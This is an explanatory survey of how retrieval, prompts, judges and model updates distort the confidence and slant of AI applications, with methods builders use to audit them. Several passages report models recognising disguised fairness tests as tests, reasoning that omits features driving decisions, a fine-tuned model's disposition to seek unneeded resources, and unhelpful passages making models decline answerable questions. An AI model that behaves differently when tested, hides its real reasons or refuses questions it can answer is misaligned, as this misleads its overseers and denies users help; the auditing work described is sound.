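Without retrieved passages, Qwen 2.5 7B declined none of the questions it was able to answer. With ten unhelpful passages, it declined 35.5% of them, and only 16.8% of the answers it gave were right, down from 41.1%. When one of the ten passages was helpful, it declined no questions. A failed search can therefore make an application refuse questions its backbone could have answered and be too confident in wrong answers.

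### From calibrated model to overconfident application

A medical study shows this change in individual models. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave nine models 2,206 multiple-choice questions and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. Each model answered without documents, with an explanation supporting the right answer, and with three documents from unrelated questions.

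The table shows four of the models. The average confidence is calculated from the study's separate averages for right and wrong answers, measured with the documents placed before the question.

| Backbone | No documents: confidence / accuracy | Supporting document | Three unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 3.8B | 57% / 52% | 96% / 86% | 85% / 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 61% / 49% | 81% / 89% | 59% / 47% |
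| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63% / 60% | 81% / 90% | 66% / 46% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% / 38% | 50% / 73% | 39% / 32% |

Phi-3.5 was fairly well calibrated on its own. When it was given unrelated documents, its accuracy stayed the same but its confidence rose by 28 percentage points. The larger Qwen model became overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell while its confidence barely changed.

A model's overconfidence without documents was a poor predictor of its overconfidence with them. Qwen 2.5 14B was the most overconfident of the four models without documents but ranked third when given unrelated ones. A builder who chose a backbone by its calibration without documents could pick one that is badly overconfident when a search returns nothing relevant.

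Ozaki and colleagues say that supporting documents improved calibration in Phi and Qwen, but on these questions they did so only for the 14B Qwen model. The two larger models in the table became underconfident with such documents, which is a safer error than overconfidence. Phi's calibration error with unrelated documents also depended on their placement. It was about 34 points when they came before the question and 43 when they came just after it.

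The models answered without reasoning first, and some handled the prompts badly. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 59% to 21%, below chance, when it received a document supporting the right answer. These results are better evidence that backbones differ in how they respond to documents than they are of how any current model would behave.

Liu and colleagues found that adding extra passages to the right one can raise a model's confidence. They gave two models the right passage, either alone or with two others. When the extra passages were irrelevant or merely related to the question, average confidence rose and calibration worsened. Calibration worsened most when the extra passages supported a wrong answer, but confidence stayed about the same.

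The choice of backbone still matters when the model answers from retrieved documents. In the same study, four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered four sets of questions using passages from two search systems. With keyword search, the average ECE ranged from 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.55 for DeepSeek's version of Qwen 7B, which had the highest error on every set with both search systems. The questions mattered even more, since with keyword search every model's ECE was below 0.27 on one set and above 0.56 on another.

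Averages can hide an application's overconfidence when its searches fail. Suppose 80% of an application's searches find a helpful document, and in those cases it is 85% confident and right 90% of the time. In the other 20%, it is 75% confident and right 35% of the time. Its average confidence is 83% and its overall accuracy is 79%, a gap of only four points, but on the failed searches the gap is 40 points. A builder has to measure those cases separately to find the problem.

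### Judging how sure scientists are

An application that reports science also has to convey how confident experts are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports with a level of confidence, from low to very high. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested whether models could supply the labels for 300 of these statements when the labels were hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time without web search and 89.3% with it. Three educated people without expertise in climate science had scored 36.2%.

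This suggests that access to evidence can matter far more than the model's own judgement. But the IPCC's reports are public and print each label in brackets after the statement, so the search may have found the labels themselves. The study did not control for this. Hiding the reports from the search system would show how well the model judges the underlying evidence.

Longer reasoning did not substitute for search. A small amount of reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 41.7% to 45.0%, but accuracy fell to 35.7% when the model could use 768 tokens. Its overestimate of the experts' confidence also grew with longer reasoning, from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with 384 tokens. Newer models may behave differently, but builders can often set how much a model reasons and test the effect.

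### Training a model to allow for bad documents

Liu and colleagues' method, NOVA, trains a model to judge its documents before it states a confidence. The model should ignore irrelevant documents and answer from memory if none helps. If documents contradict one another, it should also answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without them.

The training data come mostly from the model itself:

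1. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes misleading, related and irrelevant passages for a set of questions. The researchers combine these into groups of three passages, some with a passage that contains the right answer and some without.
2. The model being trained writes several responses to each question. In each, it says which passages could answer the question and whether they agree, then gives an answer and a percentage.
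3. The researchers discard responses that misjudge the passages or ignore the rules. From the rest, they keep the one whose confidence is closest to 100% if the answer is right or 0% if it is wrong.
4. They fine-tune the model with LoRA on about 2,000 of these responses, balanced across the kinds of passage group.

The table gives averages over four models and four sets of questions.

| Method | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
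|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Prompt containing the three rules | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and percentages only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| NOVA | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Putting the rules in the prompt reduced ECE about half as much as NOVA did, which is useful for builders who can't train their backbone. But it didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. NOVA improved both measures, while training on the percentages without the judgements about passages improved neither. With passages from a real search system instead of Gemini's, NOVA lowered the average ECE from 0.49 to 0.30.

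An ECE of 0.30 is still high. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that treats anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory. They tested only small open models on short factual answers, so the method may not work as well for long summaries or larger models.

If a model relies on its memory when documents disagree, that memory may be out of date too, for example when one document names a company's new chief executive and another names the old one. Relying on memory would also give the backbone's own tendencies more influence on subjects where documents often disagree, such as politics.

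### Repairs without retraining for confidence

*When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt-only method for applications that retrieve from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The model answers once normally, then once after being told to assume that its evidence was poor, and once after being told to assume that it had misused the evidence. Answers that survive these challenges get more confidence. The researchers report better calibration on two sets of questions without a loss of accuracy. But the method needs several calls to the model for each question, and three answers give only a coarse estimate of confidence.

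Zhou and colleagues instead compare the model's uncertainty with and without documents to decide whether it should answer from memory, use the documents or decline. They tested this with ten unhelpful passages, on a model already fine-tuned to decline when it didn't know. With their method, the model answered correctly or rightly declined 72.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% with a simple confidence cutoff. It also wrongly declined fewer questions (17.6% against 46.2%).

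The kind of refusal training matters. Another common method teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong without documents. When Qwen was given unhelpful passages, this training raised the share of answerable questions it declined from 35.5% to 67.8%.

### Turning a number into words

A builder with a good confidence score still has to communicate it to the user. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rewrite an answer so that its wording matches how likely it is to be right. The method retrieves hedging phrases, not documents as its name might suggest.

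First, the system estimates its confidence. In the version that worked best, it answers the question 20 times, groups answers with the same meaning, and takes the share in the largest group. It then corrects this number with Platt scaling, a curve fitted to questions whose answers the builder already knows:

p′ = σ(w × logit(p) + b)

Here p is the original confidence and p′ is the corrected one. The logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), maps a probability between 0 and 1 to any real number, and σ converts the result back to a probability. The fitting step chooses w and b. With invented values of w = 0.5 and b = −0.4, a confidence of 90% becomes about 67%.

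Next, the system looks up phrases that convey about 67% confidence. To build the list, the researchers had three language models rate how confident each phrase made many statements sound. They recorded the spread of the ratings as well as the average, because readers may agree about one phrase and disagree about another. Finally, another model rewrites the answer using the closest phrases.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five models. It reduced calibration error in the finished wording by 45% to 59% when the correction came from the same set of questions as the test, and by 30% to 62% when the correction came from a different set. The method also did better than telling the model to hedge.

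The main weakness is that the three models that rated the phrases also judged the finished answers. The researchers checked these models against human ratings from earlier work, but people may still read the rewritten answers differently. Producing 20 answers to each question also takes a lot of computation. The experiments didn't test failed searches, which may change the relation between agreement and accuracy. A builder would need to refit the curve on the application's own questions and documents, and probably again after every change of backbone.

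### When the interface drops the hedges

Even a well-calibrated answer can lose its qualifications before it reaches the user. A template may have room only for a date, or the builder's prompt may require a short answer. One prompt from Ren and colleagues instructs the model that if the evidence is weak it should "still provide your best possible answer" and write nothing else. Their system calculates confidence separately, but a product that used such a prompt and displayed only the answer would make a guess look the same as a well-supported fact.

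In the earlier example, the tool's ECE was 0.12. Suppose its interface now hides the percentages, and users take every answer to be 95% certain. Since 66 of the 100 answers are right, the calibration error in users' beliefs is 0.29. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows most for the 40 answers that were correctly rated at 60%, from zero to 35 points. The backbone is no worse than before, so replacing it wouldn't correct this.

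Model-based ratings can't settle how far real users are misled. Yeh and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues to support the view that people risk relying too much on wrong answers when they lack good signals of confidence. But more hedging isn't always better. If a tool put "probably" before every answer, or attached 66% to all of them, users still couldn't tell which answers to check.

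## How can a builder tell which distortions came from the backbone?

To find the cause of a distortion, a builder has to change one part of the application at a time and measure the effect. Otherwise, the builder might pay to replace the backbone and still have the fault, because it came from the interface. Suppose a company sells a tool that summarizes city council debates and adds background from news reports it retrieves. Customers complain that the summaries favour whoever opposes a proposal. The company could investigate in six steps.

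1. **State the standard.** The company decides that each side should get the same share of the summary as it had of the debate. The score is the supporters' share of the summary minus the opponents' share. In test debates where both sides made equally many points, a summary that meets the standard scores 0, and one that reports only the opponents scores −1.
2. **Build paired test items.** Each test debate comes in two versions that differ only in which side speaks first. Averaging the two scores cancels any effect of the order.
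3. **Measure the bare model.** The company sends the backbone each transcript with a one-line request for a summary and nothing else.
4. **Measure the application** on the same debates, with its real prompt, search tool and template.
5. **Swap the backbone** for at least two others and repeat both measurements, with everything else unchanged.
6. **Vary one component at a time.** On a single backbone, the company changes the prompt, restores it, then changes the search tool, and so on.

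Comparing an application with its bare model can mislead if the two run with different settings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then asked whether it would take resources or access it didn't need. With reasoning on, the model gave the desired answer about as often as a version trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. A builder who tests the bare model with reasoning on and runs the application with it off could blame the application for a difference caused by the reasoning setting.

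### Test items that can reveal a difference

A builder can test for bias by giving the model two versions of a text that differ only in a name. This works when the model judges each version separately, but it can fail when the model sees both together. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models to rank sets of four job, loan or emergency-care cases. When the four cases differed only in names that suggested different races, the models declared a tie every time. But they also declared a tie every time the cases differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show whether the models treat races equally. When the researchers asked what these requests were for, the models usually identified them as tests of fairness or bias.

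Vohra and Ravikiran varied the quality of the cases and rotated the names among them, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list. No single request then looks like a test, and the effect of the names shows up only across many requests. The rotation has to be exact. In one side experiment, rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the gap between Black and white applicants, but the two groups had different applications, and adjusting for that shrank the effect from −0.32 to −0.01.

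Two kinds of control show whether a test works. A placebo, a change that shouldn't matter, checks whether the test reports a skew that isn't there. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the neutral word "standing" at the same point in a text. "White" moved the average score by 0.025, "Black" by 0.102 and "standing" by −0.008, so the larger shifts didn't come merely from adding a word. A planted difference checks whether the test misses a real skew. Vohra and Ravikiran added known gaps to the emergency-care rankings. Their method estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. A builder who finds no skew with such a test can rule out a large one but not a small one.

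Test items also need to start at a point where their results can go up or down. A page that already ranks first, for example, can't rise when it is given a famous brand. Before changing any names, Monaco and colleagues had the models rank the real product pages and chose the page whose average rank was closest to the middle.

### Calculating the pass-through

Suppose the council tool gives these scores on three backbones.

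| Backbone | Bare model (*h*) | Application (*H*) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40 | −0.22 |
| B | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| C | +0.20 | +0.08 |

The pass-through is the slope *b* of the line through the three points, and the intercept *a* is where that line crosses *h* = 0:

b = Σ(h − h̄)(H − H̄) / Σ(h − h̄)²

a = H̄ − b·h̄

The bare scores have an average h̄ of −0.10 and differ from that average by −0.30, 0 and +0.30. The application's scores have an average H̄ of −0.07 and differ from it by −0.15, 0 and +0.15. The slope is therefore 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, and the intercept is −0.07 + 0.05 = −0.02.

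Half of the backbone's skew reaches the summaries. The intercept is the skew the summaries would be expected to have if the backbone had none, so the prompt, search tool and template together add very little. The skew that customers complained about comes mainly from the backbone. If the company wants a score within 0.05 of zero, it needs a backbone that scores between −0.06 and +0.14 on its own, or a change to the application that lowers the slope.

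If the intercept were −0.20 and the slope the same, even a perfectly neutral backbone would leave the summaries well on the opponents' side, so the company should look first at its own prompt and documents.

### How far to trust the slope

The invented points lie exactly on a line, which real scores rarely do. If the application had scored +0.02 on backbone C instead of +0.08, the slope would be 0.4, and at +0.14 it would be 0.6. Errors of 0.06 are ordinary. When every answer counts as −1 or 1, as in the two-choice political questions, a near-neutral average over 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.07.

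Errors in the bare model's scores do a different kind of harm, because they tend to flatten the line. If they are independent of the errors in the application's scores, the expected slope is roughly the true slope multiplied by

variance of true h / (variance of true h + variance of its error).

The three bare scores above have a standard deviation of 0.30. With an error of 0.10 in each, the factor is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9, and a true slope of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.45. If the backbones scored −0.15, −0.10 and −0.05 with the same error, the factor would be only 0.2 and the measured slope about 0.1. The company would wrongly conclude that its tool inherits almost nothing, because the backbones it picked were too alike to show the effect. A builder should therefore include some backbones with very different bare scores, even ones unfit for the product.

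Repeated runs show how much of the variation is chance. Kaplan had every model answer the same 180 questions twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points on one measure, although nothing had changed between them. Running the current application twice on the same inputs costs little and shows how large a gap has to be before it is worth investigating. Repeat runs are still necessary with the temperature set to zero, because some hosted models vary even then. If the application contains a fine-tuned model, the builder should also repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds.

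Resampling whole debates gives an error range for the slope. Suppose the company has 100 debates. A program draws 100 from the set at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the data for each one, including both speaking orders, every repeated run and every backbone. It then recalculates the scores and the slope. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the slopes form the range. Drawing individual summaries instead would make the range too narrow, because summaries of the same debate are not independent evidence. For the same reason, Kaplan's 180 questions counted as only 30, each in six phrasings.

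With those 30 questions, Kaplan's test would detect a change four times out of five only if it was at least about 3 points for the steadiest model, or 6.5 to 11 points for less steady ones. Halving those thresholds takes four times as many questions. Adding questions was more useful than using a better scoring model, because the scoring model accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability.

A builder who finds no difference should state how large a difference the test could have missed. Monaco and colleagues estimated that turning on web search added 0.02 mentions per 100 answers to popular brands' average advantage, with a range from −0.03 to 0.07. The advantage was about 0.87, so search could have raised it by at most about 8%.

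### What published swaps show

Resampling questions doesn't account for which backbones were chosen, and with only three or four, that choice can determine the result. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* ran four backbones through one laboratory pipeline with a balanced collection of political documents. A negative score means a liberal skew.

| Backbone | Bare model | With five documents |
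|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 | −0.135 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.225 | −0.365 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.80 | −0.42 |

The slope through these four points is 0.20, but it falls to −0.02 without Gemma and rises to 0.32 without Mistral. Refusals make the estimate even less reliable, because the bare Gemma and Mistral models declined most of the questions. Counting only the questions each model answered gives a slope of −0.47. The data show that retrieval changed the skew of all four models, but they aren't enough to estimate the pass-through even roughly. A builder can spot this problem in a minute by recalculating the slope without each backbone in turn.

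This pipeline is about as close as published work comes to the test a builder needs. Few audits from 2025 or 2026 swap the backbone inside one working product. Most compare whole products or test several models in a pipeline built for the experiment. A builder can change the model inside their own product, often by editing one line of a configuration file, but outsiders usually can't, so the best evidence about an application will probably have to come from its builder.

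### Changing one component at a time

A backbone swap shows how much of a distortion depends on the model, but not how the model produces it. Four further tests narrow down the possible mechanisms.

| Test | What a change in the output reveals | What the builder must control |
|---|---|---|
| Change only a name in the text | The model's response to that name | The text sent to the model |
| Hide information, then restore it piece by piece | The effect of each piece | The text sent to the model |
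| Turn search off | The combined effect of queries, documents and a longer prompt | A switch for search |
| Vary the mix of documents | The model's sensitivity to documents, and the skew that remains when they are balanced | Which documents the model receives |

Changing a name isolates its effect only if the rest of the text doesn't reveal the original. To check this, Monaco and colleagues had models guess the brand from pages with the name removed. A name such as "facebook.com" can also carry several associations at once, and changing it can't separate their effects.

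Hiding and restoring parts of the text can separate the associations each part carries. In the source-preference experiments, restoring web addresses alone had most of the effect of restoring everything. For the council tool, the company could remove the speakers' party labels, then their names, and see when the skew disappears.

Turning search off is the crudest of the four. If the skew stays the same, the documents may have had no effect, or they may have replaced the model's skew with a similar one, as may happen with popular brands. Varying the document mix and applying the linear model of retrieval described earlier can distinguish these cases. If the output barely changes when the documents are very different, the skew comes from something other than the documents.

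Changing one component at a time can still miss a distortion that two components produce together. Suppose the council tool scores 0 with its old prompt and old search tool, −0.02 with only the new search tool and −0.03 with only the new prompt. If the two effects added up, the score with both would be −0.05. If it is −0.20 instead, the combination accounts for the other −0.15. The new prompt might ask for "concerns residents have raised" while the new search tool returns more letters of complaint. A builder should therefore also test the main components in pairs, at least the prompt with search and the backbone with search.

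All four tests work by sending text to a model and reading its reply, so a builder can run them on a model available only through an interface, though the builder usually can't examine the model's internal activity or test the base model before instruction tuning. A provider's built-in search tool is a greater obstacle, because the builder may be able to switch it off but not to choose the documents or hide their addresses. Interfaces also differ in how much of the search they reveal. GPT-5.5's interface returned searches in the order the model made them, while Gemini's and Perplexity's did not, so Monaco and colleagues could examine the opening query only for GPT.

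### Why the model's own account is a poor test

The preferences a model states often differ from the ones it acts on, as the source-label experiments showed, so a builder can't rely on asking the backbone whether it favours one side, even though asking would be much easier. Kaplan gives a general reason to expect this mismatch when a model has changed: the same parameters that may have changed also produce the model's description of itself.

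Reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer isn't enough to identify these distortions either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) varied features of the input, such as how formally an applicant wrote, and checked whether the decision changed. Every model tested responded to some features that its written reasoning never mentioned.

The wording of a question can also influence a model's answer. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to pick the purpose of an earlier request from a list. The models chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised fairness tests, but also for 74% of placebo requests that compared no groups. When the models had to answer in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised tests as fairness tests. A model's explanation can suggest what to test, as when it mentions "typical Walmart pricing", but a builder has to change the input to get evidence.

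### When the judge shares the habit

Few builders can read thousands of summaries, so many use another language model, called a judge, to score them. The judge may have the same distortion it is supposed to detect. If the judge and the backbone both treat a drug's side effects as a minor detail, the judge will rate a summary that omits them as complete.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern on questions with known answers. Judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. They underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they couldn't recognize. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), all the judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. For this reason, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing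 Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating agreement between a judge and the model it scores as independent verification.

A jury of several judges helps less when its members make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors within juries drawn from one model correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make the errors independent. By the usual formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), five jurors whose errors correlate at 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Even the strong MiniMax judge changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing appeared in the opposite order.

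Disagreement with a second judge from another provider is still a useful warning sign. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* rescored its outputs with such a judge, and the two judges agreed on the direction of the bias in 32 of 40 settings. In the other eight, the choice of judge would have reversed the conclusion.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

People can check a sample of the judge's verdicts, and the builder can use the result to correct the rest. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how. Suppose a judge looks for summaries that omit an important qualification. The human labels give two numbers: the judge's sensitivity *q*₁, which is the share of faulty summaries it flags, and its specificity *q*₀, which is the share of sound summaries it passes. If the judge flags a share *p* of all summaries, the estimated true rate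 is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The correction can reduce the estimated share of faulty summaries to zero. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 flags 30% of summaries, the corrected estimate is (0.3 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0, because the judge would flag 30% even if no summary had a fault. In this case, Lee and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 human labels to get an error range narrower than 10 percentage points, however many summaries the judge scores.

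Kaplan argues that a judge's mistakes matter less when a builder only wants to know whether something has changed, because mistakes made equally often before and after cancel out. Even then, the measured difference is smaller than the real one. In the example above, a 10-point rise in omissions would be measured as 6 points, because the difference is multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1. A judge may also make different mistakes on different backbones.

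Suppose backbones A and B both omit the qualification in 30% of summaries. The judge passes 90% of sound summaries from either, but flags 90% of A's faulty ones and only 60% of B's, because it comes from the same family as B and tends to make the same omission. It therefore flags 34% of A's summaries and 25% of B's. If the builder measures the judge's error rates on A and applies them to both, the corrected rates are 30% and 19%, which widens the false difference. Using B's own error rates for B gives 30% for both.

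In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real case in which applying the same correction to two models was worse than applying none. Gemma 3 12B answered a set of biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was far worse at marking Gemma's answers, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with an error range that excluded any lead for it. Another method, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. When a judge is this poor, the builder should doubt both the raw and the corrected results.

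A builder who compares backbones therefore needs a labelled sample from each, which multiplies the labelling work. Pastorino and Moosavi had only about a dozen expert labels per summarizer, so they had little choice but to apply the same correction to every summarizer. A builder with three candidate backbones can collect enough labels to correct for each one separately. The labellers shouldn't know which backbone wrote each summary, and two people should label some of the summaries, since people also disagree about slant.

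### When the provider changes the model

A measured pass-through describes the application on the day of the test, and a silent update can make it out of date. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses that term for changes that a provider makes to a running model or the system around it without telling customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 hosted models over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes but had no way to confirm them.

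The simplest protection is version pinning, or requesting a dated version of a model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so an application that used that name changed backbones repeatedly without any change to its own code. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or numbered versions.

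Even when a builder pins the model version, the provider can change a safety filter or a hidden instruction without changing the version name, and customers can't verify what is running. The same GPT-5 model can also behave differently on different hosts, because Microsoft's Azure service adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks. A builder should keep to one host during a backbone swap, or test the change of host separately.

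To notice changes, the builder needs a fixed set of test requests and a record of past results. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing version *t* of a system with the next:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)].

Here *g* is the kind of response the system gives to request *x*, such as answering, declining or passing the question to a person, and *D* is the share of requests for which the kind of response changes. *D* is evidence that an update had an effect only if it exceeds what chance alone produces. Kaplan cites a 2024 comparison in which two versions of GPT were asked the same questions again and changed their answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If a repeat run of the old version changes 7% of responses and the new version changes 8%, there is little reason to suspect the update.

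*D* also misses the distortions that matter most here, because a summarizer that starts to favour one side still answers every request and so has a *D* of zero. The builder has to rerun the skew tests too, and report each distortion separately, because an overall average can hide a large change in one of them. *RADE* recommends adding a new set of requests each time, in case the builder has tuned the application to do well on the old ones.

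Running the full set of skew tests every day would be expensive, but a builder can check more cheaply whether the backbone has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which the model gives two possible next words almost equal probability. Even a slight change to the model can change which word it produces, so a few short replies are enough to detect it. This costs one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that needs only the model's text. The check doesn't show whether the backbone's framing or confidence has changed, so the builder should follow a detected change with the full set of tests, run more than once.

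## What do model providers disclose to builders?

Builders could test with less effort if providers told them where to look for problems. A company choosing a model for a news summarizer would want to know what text the model was trained on, which skews the provider has measured, how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, which topics it refuses and what changed since the last version. Providers publish a fair amount about permitted uses and changes between versions, but little about training data or skews. Rules in the EU and the US now require more documentation, but neither set of rules guarantees that builders will see the results of a provider's bias tests.

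### What providers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 criteria, each marked as met or not met. Seven companies submitted reports on their main model. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information. The table shows the results most relevant to builders.

| What a builder needs to know | What the 13 companies disclosed |
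|---|---|
| Make-up of the training data | Five gave the amount of data. On average, companies met 15% of the criteria on the data's properties. |
| Which models it derives from | Seven said. |
| Known skews and other risks | Four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Outsiders could reproduce only IBM's tests. |
| Calibration | The index has no separate criterion for this. |
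| Refusal topics | All listed prohibited uses. On average, companies met 67% of the criteria on how the model should behave. |
| Changes between versions | All published a change log, but at least six had no public policy on numbering and retiring versions. |

Companies did best on the "downstream mitigations" criteria, meeting 75% of them on average. These criteria cover information for builders, but mostly about attacks, responsible use and the detection of machine-written text. A builder could read all of this information without learning, for example, that the model leaves side effects out of medical summaries.

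IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers ask for more information because they take on the model's risks. OpenAI scored 35 and Google 41, so builders who use the best-known models get much less of it.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Much of that fall may come from changes to the index, because 55 of the criteria were new and the researchers made others stricter. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

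The index covers models from the first half of 2025. For newer ones, builders can compare the labs' documentation on Free Systems' *Model Cards* site, which also points out gaps. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes uneven progress in public reporting and a shift towards sharing information privately, which helps only the builders who receive it.

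### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act entitles builders to some private documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but providers can still protect trade secrets. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and Wan and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the start date for penalties. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, marks no change to Article 53.

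The EU requires providers to give builders only modest information about a model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the model's intended tasks, use policies, release date, size, licence and formats, along with the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it. It doesn't mention results on bias, calibration or refusals. Providers must record their evaluation results in a separate file, but that file is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request. If a provider has measured a political skew in its model, a builder who wants the figure would have to argue that the skew is a "limitation". That argument seems reasonable, but nothing in the annex explicitly supports it.

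Providers of free and open-source models don't have to provide either document if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information, unless the Act classes the model as posing a systemic risk. They still have to publish a summary of the training content. A builder who chooses an open model may therefore get less documentation, but can run tests that aren't possible on a closed model, such as examining the model's internal activity.

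Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, written by 13 independent experts, to show that they comply. By late 2025, seven of the companies in the index had signed it in full, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, AI21 Labs and Midjourney had not signed. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

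Builders who fine-tune a model can become providers themselves, with their own documentation duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when this happens. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, describes this as an indicative test of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. Builders often can't know the original figure, and for those cases artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a threshold of a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

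Few builders will come close. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Suppose a builder fine-tunes all 8 billion parameters of a model on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 10⁷ tokens in total. That takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations,

about 70,000 times less than the lower threshold.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its habits have changed. In the experiments on inherited traits, 90 examples were enough to make a Qwen model mention owls in every test answer. A company could substantially change an underlying model's habits with little computation and sell the result to other builders without owing them a provider's documentation.

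### What US agencies ask of vendors

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means models should be nonpartisan tools. The Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned these principles into purchasing rules. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

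Under the memo, agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may choose to request bias-test results, the testing method, the system prompts, the content filters and any changes the vendor has made to another company's model. Vendors that resell a model may not have all of this, and the memo acknowledges that what they can provide depends on the original developer's cooperation.

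A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires vendors to test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias and correct any material bias the government finds, at their own expense. They must also give written notice before any material change likely to affect the system's accuracy or neutrality. If the product runs on another company's model, the vendor must explain on request how its own fine-tuning is likely to affect bias. A builder who sells the department a summarizer is therefore responsible for its neutrality, even if the bias comes from an underlying model whose provider has disclosed nothing about that bias.

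The budget office and the department also define neutrality differently. The budget office's memo repeats the executive order's rule that developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The department's clause bars systems from systematically favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. Llama 3.1 8B leaned strongly liberal in the two-choice political questions described earlier, but those results don't show that Meta intended this. An unintended skew would break the department's rule but not the ban on intentional encoding. The department's standard is easier to check, because tests can measure a system's behaviour but not its developer's intent.

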